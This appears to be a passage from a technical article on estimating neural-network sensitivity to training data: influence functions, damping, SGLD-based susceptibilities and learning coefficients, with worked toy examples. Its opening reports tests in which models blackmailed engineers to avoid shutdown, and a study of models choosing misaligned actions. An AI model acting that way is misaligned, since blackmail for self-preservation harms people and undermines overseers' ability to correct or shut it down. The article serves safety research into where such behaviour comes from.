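# When local linear approximations mislead about model sensitivity in safety analyses

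## What is being estimated, and the cheap ways to estimate it

The sensitivity of a trained neural network is how much a chosen quantity, such as its error on a text or how often it gives dangerous answers, changes when someone alters its training data, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes from an input). Safety researchers use sensitivities to trace a bad behaviour to the training documents that caused it, or to judge whether the effects of safety training will last after a later change to the weights. Measuring a sensitivity exactly can require retraining the model, so in practice researchers estimate it from derivatives at the trained weights or from samples of nearby weights.

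In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported tests in which models from several companies, facing fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's behaviour largely to gaps in safety training, which let the model fall back on expectations about AI from pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text). It most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. The company said on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). That is a claim about what would have happened with different training data, but the company tested it only by adding documents, not by removing the stories about evil AIs. Adding text about the principles Claude should follow, together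 with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing documents like those stories from the training data, using smaller models and a broader set of behaviours than blackmail. It compared two models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in scenarios based on AI safety writing. The first chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the second 31%, so removing the documents reduced the behaviour, but most of it remained.

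That answer took a training run of roughly 20,000 hours on H100 processors, and each different set of documents needs a new run. Doing this for frontier models is prohibitively expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs behind its released models. Measuring the effects of single documents would take thousands of times as many runs. One document's effect can also be too small to distinguish from chance, because two runs on identical data with different random seeds already differ a little.

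People will still want such answers, though. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) argues that alignment techniques in practice are ordinary training methods applied to different data, so what needs to be predicted is the effect of the data.

### Loss, slope and curvature

Write the d weights of a model as one long vector w, and the trained weights as w₀. The loss ℓᵢ(w) on example i is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that example, and L(w) is the average of these losses over the n training examples. The gradient ∇L lists the d slopes of L, one for each weight. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives, which records how each slope changes as each weight moves. A Taylor expansion uses both to predict the loss after a small displacement δ:

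L(w₀ + δ) ≈ L(w₀) + ∇L·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Stopping the expansion after the gradient term gives a first-order estimate, which treats the response as a straight line. The same approximation can be applied to activations. Activation patching replaces an internal activation and reruns the model to measure the effect, while attribution patching uses a gradient to predict that effect without the rerun. Keeping the Hessian term gives a quadratic approximation in the weights. At a minimum of L the gradient is zero, so the Hessian term is the first term in the expansion that can describe how the loss rises.

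For the 6.9-billion-parameter models above, H would have nearly 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Away from an exact minimum, H can also have negative curvature in some directions, which breaks formulas that assume the loss curves upward in every direction. Practitioners therefore often use the Fisher matrix instead, which contains the second derivatives of the divergence between the trained model's predictions and those of a perturbed copy. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which drops the part of the Hessian that can produce negative curvature and equals the Fisher matrix for the usual language-model loss.

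### Influence functions and damping

Suppose the training objective is Σ ρⱼℓⱼ(w), where ρⱼ is 1 for a normal example and 0 for a deleted one. Let φ(w) be the quantity of interest, say the model's loss on a blackmailing reply. How does φ change as ρᵢ changes? At the minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, and it must stay zero as the minimum moves. Differentiating that condition with respect to ρᵢ gives

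nH (dw/dρᵢ) + ∇ℓᵢ = 0

Solving for dw/dρᵢ and applying the chain rule yields the influence function:

dφ/dρᵢ = −(1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

(The factor 1/n disappears if the losses are summed instead of averaged.) The gradient ∇ℓᵢ describes how the loss on example i changes with the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less, and ∇φ converts that into a change in φ. Deleting the example takes ρᵢ from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect of deletion is the negative of this number.

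The derivation assumes that w₀ is a minimum and that H is invertible. Large networks violate both conditions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that their optima are not unique and that training usually stops at weights that are neither optimal nor stationary. The standard fix is damping, which adds a constant μ to the diagonal of H and uses (H + μI)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹.

Damping changes what the influence formula estimates. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that damping amounts to adding a penalty to the loss for distance from the trained weights w₀. The damped formula then predicts where this particular model would settle if an example were reweighted and the weights were kept close to their current values. *Steering by Influence* calls this target the proximal Bregman response function. It differs from what a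 model would have become if it had been trained from scratch without the evil-AI stories.

The damping term μ can also be large relative to the curvature. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes that deep networks usually have a few large curvatures, with the vast majority near zero. In the near-zero directions μ outweighs the curvature, so the damped inverse approaches (1/μ)I and the influence function approaches a rescaled dot product of two gradients. An analyst can therefore run a second-order computation and get what is nearly a first-order estimate.

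### Why the curvature vanishes

A minimum is degenerate when some directions in weight space have zero curvature there. The Hessian then has no inverse.

The smallest network with this trouble has two weights in series and computes f(x) = abx. If the target is f(x) = x, the loss is proportional to (ab − 1)². Doubling a and halving b leaves f unchanged, and every point on the curve ab = 1 minimizes the loss. At a = b = 1, all four entries of the Hessian of (ab − 1)² are 2. The curvature is 4 in the direction where both weights increase equally and 0 in the direction where one increases as much as the other decreases.

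In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) study deep linear networks, which multiply an input by several matrices in turn. Every minimum is non-degenerate with one layer, but with two or more, infinitely many settings of the weights compute the same function, even though the extra layers don't let the network express any new functions. Practical networks have similar symmetries. With the common ReLU activation, for example, multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. Unused capacity also causes degeneracy, because if every weight leaving a unit is zero, the weights entering it have no effect on the output.

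The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate a minimum is. Let V(η) be the volume of weights near w₀ with loss at most η above the minimum. If the loss is a bowl with positive curvature in all d directions, the region's width in each direction is proportional to √η, and V(η) shrinks like η to the power d/2. In general, as η goes to zero,

V(η) ≈ c η^λ (−log η)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number (1 for the bowl) and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A non-degenerate minimum has λ = d/2. In the two-weight network the nearly optimal weights form a strip along the curve, with a width proportional to √η and a length that does not shrink. There λ is ½, where counting parameters would give 1. Singular learning theory, the statistical theory of models with degenerate minima, treats a lower λ as a sign of a simpler solution.

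### Averages over nearby weights

One way around the missing inverse is to stop differentiating at a single point and look at a population of good weights. The tempered posterior is a probability distribution over weights with density proportional to exp(−t L(w)), times whatever prior one chooses, where t = nβ. At β = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior; a smaller β admits weights with higher loss. Someone studying one particular trained model wants only its neighbourhood, and so takes a Gaussian around w₀ as the prior. The result is the localized posterior:

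p(w) ∝ exp(−t L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²)

The strength γ has the same effect as damping. The Laplace approximation replaces L in this formula with its second-order Taylor expansion at a minimum w₀, so the density becomes a Gaussian with covariance (tH + γI)⁻¹. This is the damped inverse Hessian with μ = γ/t, divided by t. If γ = 0, the covariance is (tH)⁻¹, which does not exist at a degenerate minimum. Versions that need less compute simplify H further, and *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) warns that versions which discard curvature give the discarded directions zero variance, which makes the model look more certain than it should.

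Now perturb the data. Mix the training distribution q with a second distribution q′, for instance one richer in science fiction, in the proportions 1 − h and h. The loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Write ⟨φ⟩ for the average of φ under the posterior, with a subscript h after the perturbation:

⟨φ⟩ₕ = ∫ φ exp(−t(L + hΔL)) π dw ÷ ∫ exp(−t(L + hΔL)) π dw

Here π is the prior, Gaussian or otherwise, and it does not depend on h. Differentiating either integral with respect to h brings down a factor −tΔL. By the quotient rule, at h = 0,

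d⟨φ⟩/dh = −t (⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −t Cov[φ, ΔL]

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the susceptibility of φ as this derivative divided by t, so it equals −Cov[φ, ΔL]. Because the covariance contains no perturbed quantity, a researcher can predict the response to new data from how φ and ΔL fluctuate together under the old data.

Reweighting a single document i changes ⟨φ⟩ at the rate −β Cov[φ, ℓᵢ], which Kreer and colleagues call the Bayesian influence function. The covariance is taken over many slightly different copies of the model, all about equally good overall. If the copies that predict a certain evil-AI story well also tend to assign high probability to the blackmailing reply, the losses on the story and the reply have a positive covariance, and giving the story more weight should make the reply likelier. At a non-degenerate minimum, the covariance reduces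 to the influence function as t grows, but it doesn't require a Hessian. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, stress that it stays well defined when the Hessian has no inverse.

A susceptibility is an exact derivative of a posterior average, but no company trains models by drawing them from a posterior. Hoogland acknowledges that the theory uses an idealized Bayesian learner as a stand-in for the real training procedure, and that experiments have to test whether its predictions carry over. The settings β and γ are also part of the definition, so changing either one changes which sensitivity is measured. Kreer and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose them.

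### Drawing the samples

Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a large network, so researchers sample. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts at w₀ and repeats one step:

wₛ₊₁ = wₛ − (ε/2) [t ∇Lₘ(wₛ) + γ(wₛ − w₀)] + √ε ξₛ

Lₘ is the loss on a small random batch of m training examples, ε is the step size, and ξₛ is fresh standard Gaussian noise for every weight. The first term in the brackets moves the weights toward lower loss, the second pulls them back toward w₀, and the noise keeps the chain from settling. The researcher may discard an initial stretch of the chain, and each w visited after that counts as a draw. The sample covariance of φ and ℓᵢ over these draws gives the susceptibility. The same chain gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient, t(⟨L⟩ − L(w₀)), which is the average excess loss multiplied by t.

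With an infinitely small step and unlimited time, this method would sample the right distribution under fairly mild conditions. At finite step sizes, most existing guarantees assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. The sampling method may therefore bias the estimate, in addition to the noise from a limited number of draws.

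### Two linearizations

Statements that a method "assumes linearity" or "is only local" run together two approximations that fail for different reasons.

One approximation replaces the loss with a parabola in the weights. The influence function and the Laplace approximation both depend on it, and it is inaccurate when the loss near w₀ is not parabolic, as at degenerate minima. Sampling with SGLD avoids it by using the gradient of the actual loss at the chain's current weights. Researchers can also test the parabola directly. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compares the Fisher parabola with the actual divergence at the same displaced weights.

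The other approximation extrapolates from very small perturbations to larger ones. A susceptibility is a slope at h = 0. Linear response multiplies that slope by h = 0.1 to predict the effect of a ten per cent change in the data, which assumes that the slope stays constant between h = 0 and h = 0.1. Sampling does not remove this assumption. Elliott and Murfet say that the linear approximation holds only for small perturbations, and they treat the size as a setting to tune by trial and error.

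Linear response can fail even when the losses are exactly quadratic. Suppose a model has a single weight w, with loss ½w² on the old data and (9/2)(w − 1)² on the new. Under a mixture with proportion h of new data, the best weight is 9h/(1 + 8h), which has slope 9 at h = 0. At h = 0.1, linear response therefore predicts 0.9, but the true value is 0.5. The error arises because the new loss has higher curvature than the old one, so the mixture's curvature increases with h, and the slope at h = 0 doesn't account for that increase. Perfect sampling of the original posterior would give the same slope and the same wrong prediction.

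In the question about blackmail, removing one story is a tiny perturbation, so the main worry is the shape of the loss. Removing most discussion of AI, as Tice and colleagues did, changes about a tenth of the corpus, and extrapolating that far may give the wrong answer even with an excellent estimate of the slope. Shrinking the perturbation distinguishes the two errors, because the extrapolation error shrinks faster than the effect, while an error from fitting the wrong parabola to the loss stays in proportion to it.

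The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Influence functions are usually applied to large models with EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer by a product of two much smaller matrices. Kreer and colleagues note that this structure introduces an error that more data cannot remove, and that the method covers only linear and convolutional layers. Sampling has no such fixed error in its formula, but it requires evaluating the loss on every example of interest at every draw.

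| Estimate | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate, including attribution patching | A straight-line response to the change | A few gradient computations |
| Damped influence function | A parabola near the trained weights; a straight-line response to the data change | Fitting an approximate inverse curvature (with EK-FAC, growing with the cube of layer width), then gradients for each example |
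| Laplace approximation | A parabola near the trained weights, hence a Gaussian spread | A similar curvature fit |
| Susceptibility from SGLD | A posterior that stands in for training; a chain that has explored the neighbourhood; for finite changes, a straight-line response | Losses on all examples of interest at every draw |
| Local learning coefficient from SGLD | A chain that has explored the neighbourhood | Average training loss over many draws |
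| Retraining | An effect larger than the chance differences between runs | At least one full training run per question |

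## Small models whose exact answer is known

Exact posterior averages can be calculated by hand for a model with one or two weights, but not for a large language model. For deep linear networks of any size, a formula gives the local learning coefficient. With these exact answers, an analyst can see which approximation failed and by how much. Safety work uses such checks indirectly. Researchers who trace a behaviour to training documents by sampling must choose sampler settings, and *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) chose them by requiring the sampler to reproduce known coefficients in a deep linear network.

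### Where the parabola is right

Suppose the loss curves upward in every direction at w₀. As t grows, the posterior narrows to a Gaussian with covariance (tH)⁻¹. Across so small a region both φ and ΔL are nearly straight lines, which gives

Cov[φ, ΔL] = (1/t) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ΔL + O(1/t²)

The susceptibility is minus this covariance. Elliott and Murfet conclude that it equals the influence function, −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ΔL, divided by t, plus terms of order 1/t². Multiplying by t gives the actual response d⟨φ⟩/dh, so the influence function's error shrinks like 1/t. If the loss curves upward in every direction at the minimum and t is large, the only advantage of sampling is that it avoids inverting H.

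The leading term contains the inverse Hessian, so a direction with curvature 0.001 counts a thousand times as much as one with curvature 1. This is a problem because higher-order terms matter soonest in the flattest directions.

One observable behaves differently even in a proper bowl. Take φ to be the excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), whose average, multiplied by t, estimates the local learning coefficient. Its gradient at w₀ is zero, so its influence function is zero and the covariance starts at order 1/t². For the loss ℓ on a single example, Elliott and Murfet obtain

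Cov[K, ℓ − L] = (1/2t²) tr(H⁻¹∇²ℓ − I) − (1/2t²) (H⁻¹∇ℓ)·τ + O(1/t³)

The i-th entry of τ is Σ Tᵢⱼₖ(H⁻¹)ⱼₖ, summed over j and k, where T contains the third derivatives of L. This vector is the gradient of log det H, and −H⁻¹∇ℓ is the direction in which extra weight on the example moves the minimum. The sign of their dot product therefore shows whether the example pushes the weights toward a narrower or wider part of the bowl. In an exact parabola the curvature is the same everywhere, so τ is zero and the term disappears. Elliott and Murfet treat this term as the one that shows which data couple to which weight directions.

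The trace term remains, and it compares the curvature of the example's own loss with the average curvature. Elliott and Murfet set it aside as uninformative about structure because it averages to zero over the data, but so does the term with τ, since gradients average to zero at a minimum. For a single example the trace term can be far from zero: it is 4/t² when the example's loss has curvature 9 and the average is 1. Baker and colleagues measured structured susceptibilities in small transformers, which Elliott and Murfet call direct evidence of non-zero third derivatives. But differences in curvature between examples could also produce structure, and the expansion assumes an invertible Hessian, which such networks generally lack.

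### One weight with a quartic loss

Now let L(w) = w⁴ with a single weight trained to w₀ = 0, and set t = 10,000 and γ = 1. The localized posterior is proportional to exp(−10,000w⁴ − ½w²).

The second derivative of the loss is 12w², which is zero at the minimum, so the Laplace approximation drops the loss altogether. It keeps only the damping term −½w², which gives a Gaussian with variance 1. Without the damping, the true posterior would have variance Γ(3/4)/(Γ(1/4)√t), or 0.338/100, where Γ is the gamma function. Including the damping γ lowers this by about 0.2%, so the variance is about 0.0034 and the standard deviation 0.058. The average loss is 3 for weights drawn from the Gaussian and 0.000025 for weights drawn from the true posterior.

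Next, we add −hw to the loss, with h = 0.1, as if new data favoured a larger weight. Then ΔL = −w, and the covariance formula gives d⟨w⟩/dh = t Var(w).

| Estimate of the shift in w | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damped influence function | 10,000 × 1 × 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Linear response from the true posterior | 10,000 × 0.0034 × 0.1 | about 3.4 |
| Actual shift | solve 4w³ = 0.1 | about 0.29 |

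The damped influence function predicts w = 1,000, where the damping force γw alone balances the tilt's force th = 1,000. The calculation omits the quartic wall, and the real loss at that weight is about 10¹². Replacing the Gaussian with the true posterior restores the wall and reduces the prediction by a factor of nearly 300, to 3.4. This is still more than eleven times too large, and would give a loss of about 130 on the tilted data.

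Minimizing w⁴ − 0.1w gives the actual answer, w = 0.292. The curvature there is about 1.03, so the regular expansion applies and puts the posterior average only about 0.0003 below the minimum. Perfect samples account for the shape of the loss, so the remaining error comes from the linear extrapolation. The minimum moves as the cube root of h/4, steeply at first and then more slowly, while linear response keeps the initial slope. That slope is reliable only for tilts too weak to move the weight beyond the posterior's own width, which here means h well below 1/(t × 0.058), or 0.0017. A tilt of 0.1 is nearly sixty times that. An analyst who did not know the answer could detect this error by repeating the prediction at several values of h.

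More data makes the extrapolation worse. The slope at h = 0 is roughly 0.338√t, so at t = 1,000,000 linear response predicts a shift of 34, but the posterior average of the weight moves by only 0.29. At t = 100, it predicts 0.33 and the average moves by 0.25. The choice of t therefore affects how far from h = 0 the linear approximation stays accurate. Lowering t extends that distance, but the average then covers a wider range of weights, many of them worse than the trained one.

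A damping of about 296 would make the influence function reproduce the true variance, and a damping of about 3,400 would make it reproduce the true shift at h = 0.1. Neither value appears in the Hessian, so the analyst would need to know the answer already to choose it. The damping that fits h = 0.1 also fails at other values of h, because the damped prediction grows in proportion to h and the true shift does not.

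### What the rank of the Hessian can tell

The two-weight loss L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂)² has a degenerate minimum at the origin. The loss is zero along both axes, and every second derivative is zero at the origin, so the Hessian there has rank 0. Counting parameters would give a learning coefficient of 2/2 = 1, and counting curved directions would give 0.

Both are wrong. Within the square where each weight lies between −1 and 1, the weights with loss at most η satisfy |w₁w₂| ≤ √η, and they fill an area of

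V(η) = 4√η (1 + ½ log(1/η))

As η goes to zero, this shrinks like √η times a logarithm, so λ = ½ and m = 2 in the volume law. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) gives the general rule for losses that are a product of even powers. With a flat prior, a factor w^(2k) contributes 1/(2k), λ is the smallest contribution, and m is the number of weights that attain it. The rule gives λ = ½ here and λ = ¼ for w⁴. A network with one tanh unit, θ₁tanh(θ₂x), also has this loss after a change of variables when the target is zero.

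The Hessian still constrains λ. Let r be its rank at a minimum of the loss, and let d be the number of weights. The splitting lemma gives coordinates near the minimum in which the excess loss is ‖u‖² + g(v), where u has r coordinates and v has the other d − r. The function g is never negative, and its value, gradient and Hessian are all zero at the minimum. The change of coordinates is smooth and invertible, so it alters volumes only by bounded factors and does not change the exponent λ.

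To prove the lower bound on λ, we use the fact that any weights with excess loss at most η must have ‖u‖² ≤ η. For every v, this confines u to a ball whose volume is proportional to η^(r/2). The volume of these weights therefore shrinks at least that fast as η → 0, so λ ≥ r/2.

For the upper bound, expand g. It has no terms below third order, and a leading cubic term would make g negative on one side of the minimum, so g(v) ≤ C‖v‖⁴ for some constant C. Every point with ‖u‖² ≤ η/2 and ‖v‖⁴ ≤ η/(2C) is then good enough, and these points fill a volume proportional to η^(r/2 + (d−r)/4). Together,

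r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) rigorously proves the lower bound, which others had sketched. The upper bound comes from a blog post, *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (Bushnaq, 2024), which derives it by rescaling an integral instead of comparing volumes. Its first version had a 3 instead of the current 4.

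For the loss (w₁w₂)², the Hessian has rank 0 at the origin, which bounds the coefficient λ between 0 and ½. At (1, 0), on one of the axes, the rank is 1 and the bounds are ½ and ¾. λ is ½ at both points, so it equals the upper bound at the origin and the lower bound at (1, 0). The Hessian at the origin is also zero for w₁⁴w₂², so it cannot distinguish this loss from (w₁w₂)², even though λ there is ¼ instead of ½.

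Muta and Imaizumi work through a slightly larger case, a two-layer linear network with three inputs, two hidden units, ten outputs and 26 weights, whose target is a matrix of rank 1. They pick three minima that all compute the target exactly and find coefficients of 7, 10.5 and 7. At the third, where the spare hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the Hessian has rank 12. The lower bound there is 6 and the upper bound is 9.5. The gap between the lower bound and the true value of 7 comes from fourth-order terms.

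In a large network the bounds are usually too far apart to be very useful. If 1% of directions have curvature, λ lies between 0.005d and about 0.25d, a fifty-fold range. The rank is also hard to determine, because computed eigenvalues tend to shrink gradually toward zero without a clear break. In small networks with GELU activations (a smooth relative of ReLU), Muta and Imaizumi estimated λ with SGLD and found that the number of large eigenvalues was roughly at most 2λ. With ReLU, which violates the smoothness assumption of their theorem, the results did not clearly support the bound. Muta and Imaizumi suggest using the estimated λ to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero. Bushnaq proposes the reverse, estimating λ from the number of zero eigenvalues. Both approaches are reasonable, but once one quantity is used to set the other, it can't also serve as an independent check.

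### Deep linear networks as a test of samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark from networks that are degenerate, as large as one likes, and still have known coefficients. The values come from a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. Let the network have M layers of weights, with N₀ inputs, N_M outputs and N₁, N₂ and so on units in between, and let the matrix it has to learn have rank k. Each width exceeds k by some spare amount Nᵢ − k. The formula selects the ℓ + 1 widths with the least to spare, with inequalities to fix where the selection stops, and gives

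λ = ½k(N₀ + N_M − k) + a(ℓ − a)/4ℓ − (ℓ − 1)S²/4ℓ + ½P

S is the sum of the selected spare widths, P is the sum of their products over all pairs, and a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first term is half the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank k, and the rest accounts for spare width. The smallest interesting case is the loss (w₁w₂)², which has two layers, every width equal to 1 and a target of zero. Then k = 0, ℓ = 2, S = 3, P = 3 and a = 1, and the formula gives 1/8 − 9/8 + 3/2 = ½, which matches the area calculation.

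Hitchcock and Hoogland generated networks in four size classes, of roughly 100 thousand, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. Networks in the smallest class had 2 to 10 layers of 50 to 500 units, and those in the largest had 2 to 40 layers of 500 to 3,000. They drew the true weights at random and, with probability one half for each layer, set some rows or columns to zero, which lowers the layer's rank and varies the degeneracy. They used 100 networks for each setting. Every chain started at the true weights and ran for 50,000 steps on a million data points, in batches of 500, with γ = 1 and t = n/log n, about 72,000. They discarded the first 90% of each chain.

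They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD;
- RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which divides each weight's step size by a running average of the size of its gradients;
- an Adam-like version, which also smooths the gradient over time;
- SGHMC, which adds momentum and friction;
- SGNHT, which adjusts the friction as it goes.

The score was the relative error (λ̂ − λ)/λ, where λ̂ is the estimated coefficient.

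Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but at those step sizes a significant fraction of the plain SGLD chains diverged and returned no estimate. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had less spread for a given average error. This advantage was clear for networks with at least 1 million parameters and less clear at 100,000. These versions were also better at ranking networks by their true coefficients. Good rankings appeared at smaller step sizes than accurate values did, so a sampler can be good enough to show whether a coefficient rose during training even if it doesn't estimate the value accurately.

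Above a certain step size, the RMSProp version fails abruptly. Its estimates jump orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible value, and its loss trace spikes. The Adam version degrades gradually, with nothing obviously wrong in the trace. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp partly because an analyst who doesn't know the right answer can still see the failure. In a four-layer language model, where they had no exact coefficient to compare against, RMSProp again gave consistent estimates over more step sizes than plain SGLD.

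How much does an average error near zero prove? On a parabola, the effect of the step size is easy to compute. If the loss has curvature κ in some direction, write K₀ = tκ + γ. Each SGLD step then multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 − εK₀/2 and adds noise of variance ε. The variance settles at

1 / (K₀(1 − εK₀/4))

instead of the correct 1/K₀. It is slightly too large for small steps and has no limit once εK₀ reaches 4. A chain that starts at the minimum and takes very small steps has the opposite fault, because it has not yet spread out when it stops. An estimate that is too low at one end and too high at the other will pass through the right value somewhere, even if no single step size samples correctly. The width of the accurate range is better evidence than the existence of an accurate point, and on width the preconditioned samplers did best.

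Degenerate minima are slow to explore because the steepest direction limits the step size ε. For the loss (w₁w₂)² with t = 10,000, the curvature across the axis near (1, 0) is 20,000, so ε must stay below 0.0002. Along the axis the loss is flat, so the chain moves in random steps of about √ε and needs at least 5,000 of them to travel a distance of 1. Giving each weight its own step size helps only where the flat directions line up with individual weights, because weights with small gradients can then take longer steps.

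The benchmark also checks only one average, the excess loss, but a susceptibility depends on covariances, which can be wrong even when that average is right. Suppose a chain on (w₁w₂)² moves out along one axis and never returns to explore the other. The loss is a parabola across that axis, so the chain gives a coefficient of about ½, the correct value. But it has missed half of the zero-loss weights, and any covariance that depends on them will be wrong. A sampler that fails this benchmark should not be trusted with influence estimates, but passing does not show that its estimates are accurate.

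### Why convergence theorems do not apply

The losses of deep linear networks fall outside the usual guarantees for SGLD, and Hitchcock and Hoogland collect results showing that Langevin sampling with finite steps can diverge on such losses. Roberts and Tweedie (1996) found that it fails to converge for certain polynomial losses with degenerate critical points. Mattingly and colleagues (2002) gave examples where it diverges at any step size, and Hutzenthaler and colleagues (2011) proved that it diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

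Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with M layers is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights, so its gradient has degree 2M − 1. For a network of 40 layers, the loss has degree 80 and the gradient has degree 79. The pull toward w₀ grows only linearly, so it cannot offset the growth of the gradient.

The quartic example shows how this happens and why it may not matter in practice. Ignoring the small pull γ, one SGLD step with exact gradients sends w to w(1 − 2εtw²) plus noise. If w² is larger than 1/(εt), the step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started. The next overshoot is larger, and the chain diverges. Because the noise is Gaussian, some step will carry the chain past that threshold given unlimited time, however small ε is.

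But the time before the chain diverges depends strongly on ε. With t = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the threshold is at |w| = 0.32. Each step adds noise of about 0.03, so a chain of 50,000 steps will almost never reach the threshold. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.1, the same size as the noise in one step, and the chain diverges almost at once. The good estimates from finite chains are therefore compatible with the theorem that the chain eventually diverges, because they come from long before it does.

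This argument concerns a single weight, and nobody has a corresponding guarantee for networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem. Restricting the theory to a bounded region of weights would not solve it, because their chains have a Gaussian pull instead of a hard boundary. For the same reason, their experiments do not meet the exact conditions of Aoyagi's formula or of the theorem behind the estimator. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, proved that susceptibilities estimated from a finite dataset converge to the true ones as t grows and β shrinks, even at degenerate minima. Their proof assumes exact draws from the posterior and explicitly excludes the bias from SGLD.

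### Later tests of the samplers

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the estimator t(⟨L⟩ − L(w₀)) and applied it to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Later work has mostly found problems with parts of the method other than the sampler.

Even perfect samples give the wrong coefficient at finite t. For (w₁w₂)² with t = 10,000 and γ = 1, the exact average gives t⟨L⟩ ≈ 0.41, not 0.5. The gap shrinks like 1/log t, so a hundred times more data would raise the value only to 0.44. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) tested estimators on this loss and the parabola u² at the same t, using the lower finite-t value as the target for the degenerate case. Comparing with 0.5 instead would make a correct sampler look biased.

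The baseline L(w₀) causes a different error. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the loss still slopes at w₀ and the chain moves to points with lower loss. For a linear loss with gradient g, Cai shows that the estimator returns −t²‖g‖²/γ. The learning coefficient is never negative, so this value reflects the slope and the strength of the pull toward w₀, not degeneracy. Cai therefore uses Imai's alternative, t² times the variance of the loss, which needs no baseline. On the same linear loss, it returns t²‖g‖²/γ, which is harder to recognize as an artefact because it is positive.

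The variance can also mislead, because researchers usually evaluate the loss on small batches, which adds noise. Cai measured that noise by evaluating several batches at the same weights, and subtracted it. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, the noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. Between epochs 40 and 100, the raw variance fell in every run. At the main localization strength, the corrected variance reached a low point in mid-training and then rose in all five, so an analyst using the raw variance to detect changes in the model would have got the direction wrong.

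Settings tuned on one model may also fail on another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) applied an SGLD configuration fixed on a GELU network to a small network with squared-ReLU units. The estimate for the whole model was 157 ± 57, and the paper concludes that the configuration does not transfer. Sampling only the weights of one block gave a much tighter 147 ± 2. The estimate for a single dead unit was negative, and no calibration setting fixed it. Calibrating on deep linear networks and then moving to a transformer, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* did in part, carries the same risk. That paper confirmed the advantage of RMSProp over plain SGLD and found that two of RMSProp's internal constants hardly mattered within a certain range, but both results come from a linear network.

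Hitchcock and Hoogland say that deep linear networks may not contain every kind of degeneracy, and they ask for more test cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) provides a large family of them by giving an algorithm that computes the exact learning coefficient λ of any polynomial loss in two weights. The algorithm plots the exponents of each term as a point in the plane, attaches a quadrant extending up and to the right of each point, and takes the convex hull. If the coordinates are suitable and the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. Most of the algorithm's work is finding suitable coordinates. For w₁²w₂², the region's corner is at (2, 2), so the diagonal enters there and λ = ½. For w₁⁴w₂², the corner is at (4, 2), the diagonal enters at (4, 4), and λ = ¼.

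They applied the algorithm to networks with polynomial activations that reuse the same two weights in every layer, and found that adding layers can lower the coefficient. They offer the exact values for calibrating samplers. Even with only two weights, such losses include kinds of degeneracy that products of matrices may not have. A sampler that gets these losses wrong is unlikely to do better on a network with a billion weights.

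## A billion-parameter language model: curvature and sampling compared

Developers want to know when a model acquires a capability during training, and which parts of the network carry it. Interventions can answer this, but researchers must design them by hand for every task. They can estimate learning coefficients automatically for every part of a network at every saved checkpoint, so if the coefficients changed whenever a mechanism formed, developers could use those changes as a warning. Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026) present DevInterp, a software library for computing such estimates, as part of a safety agenda with that aim.

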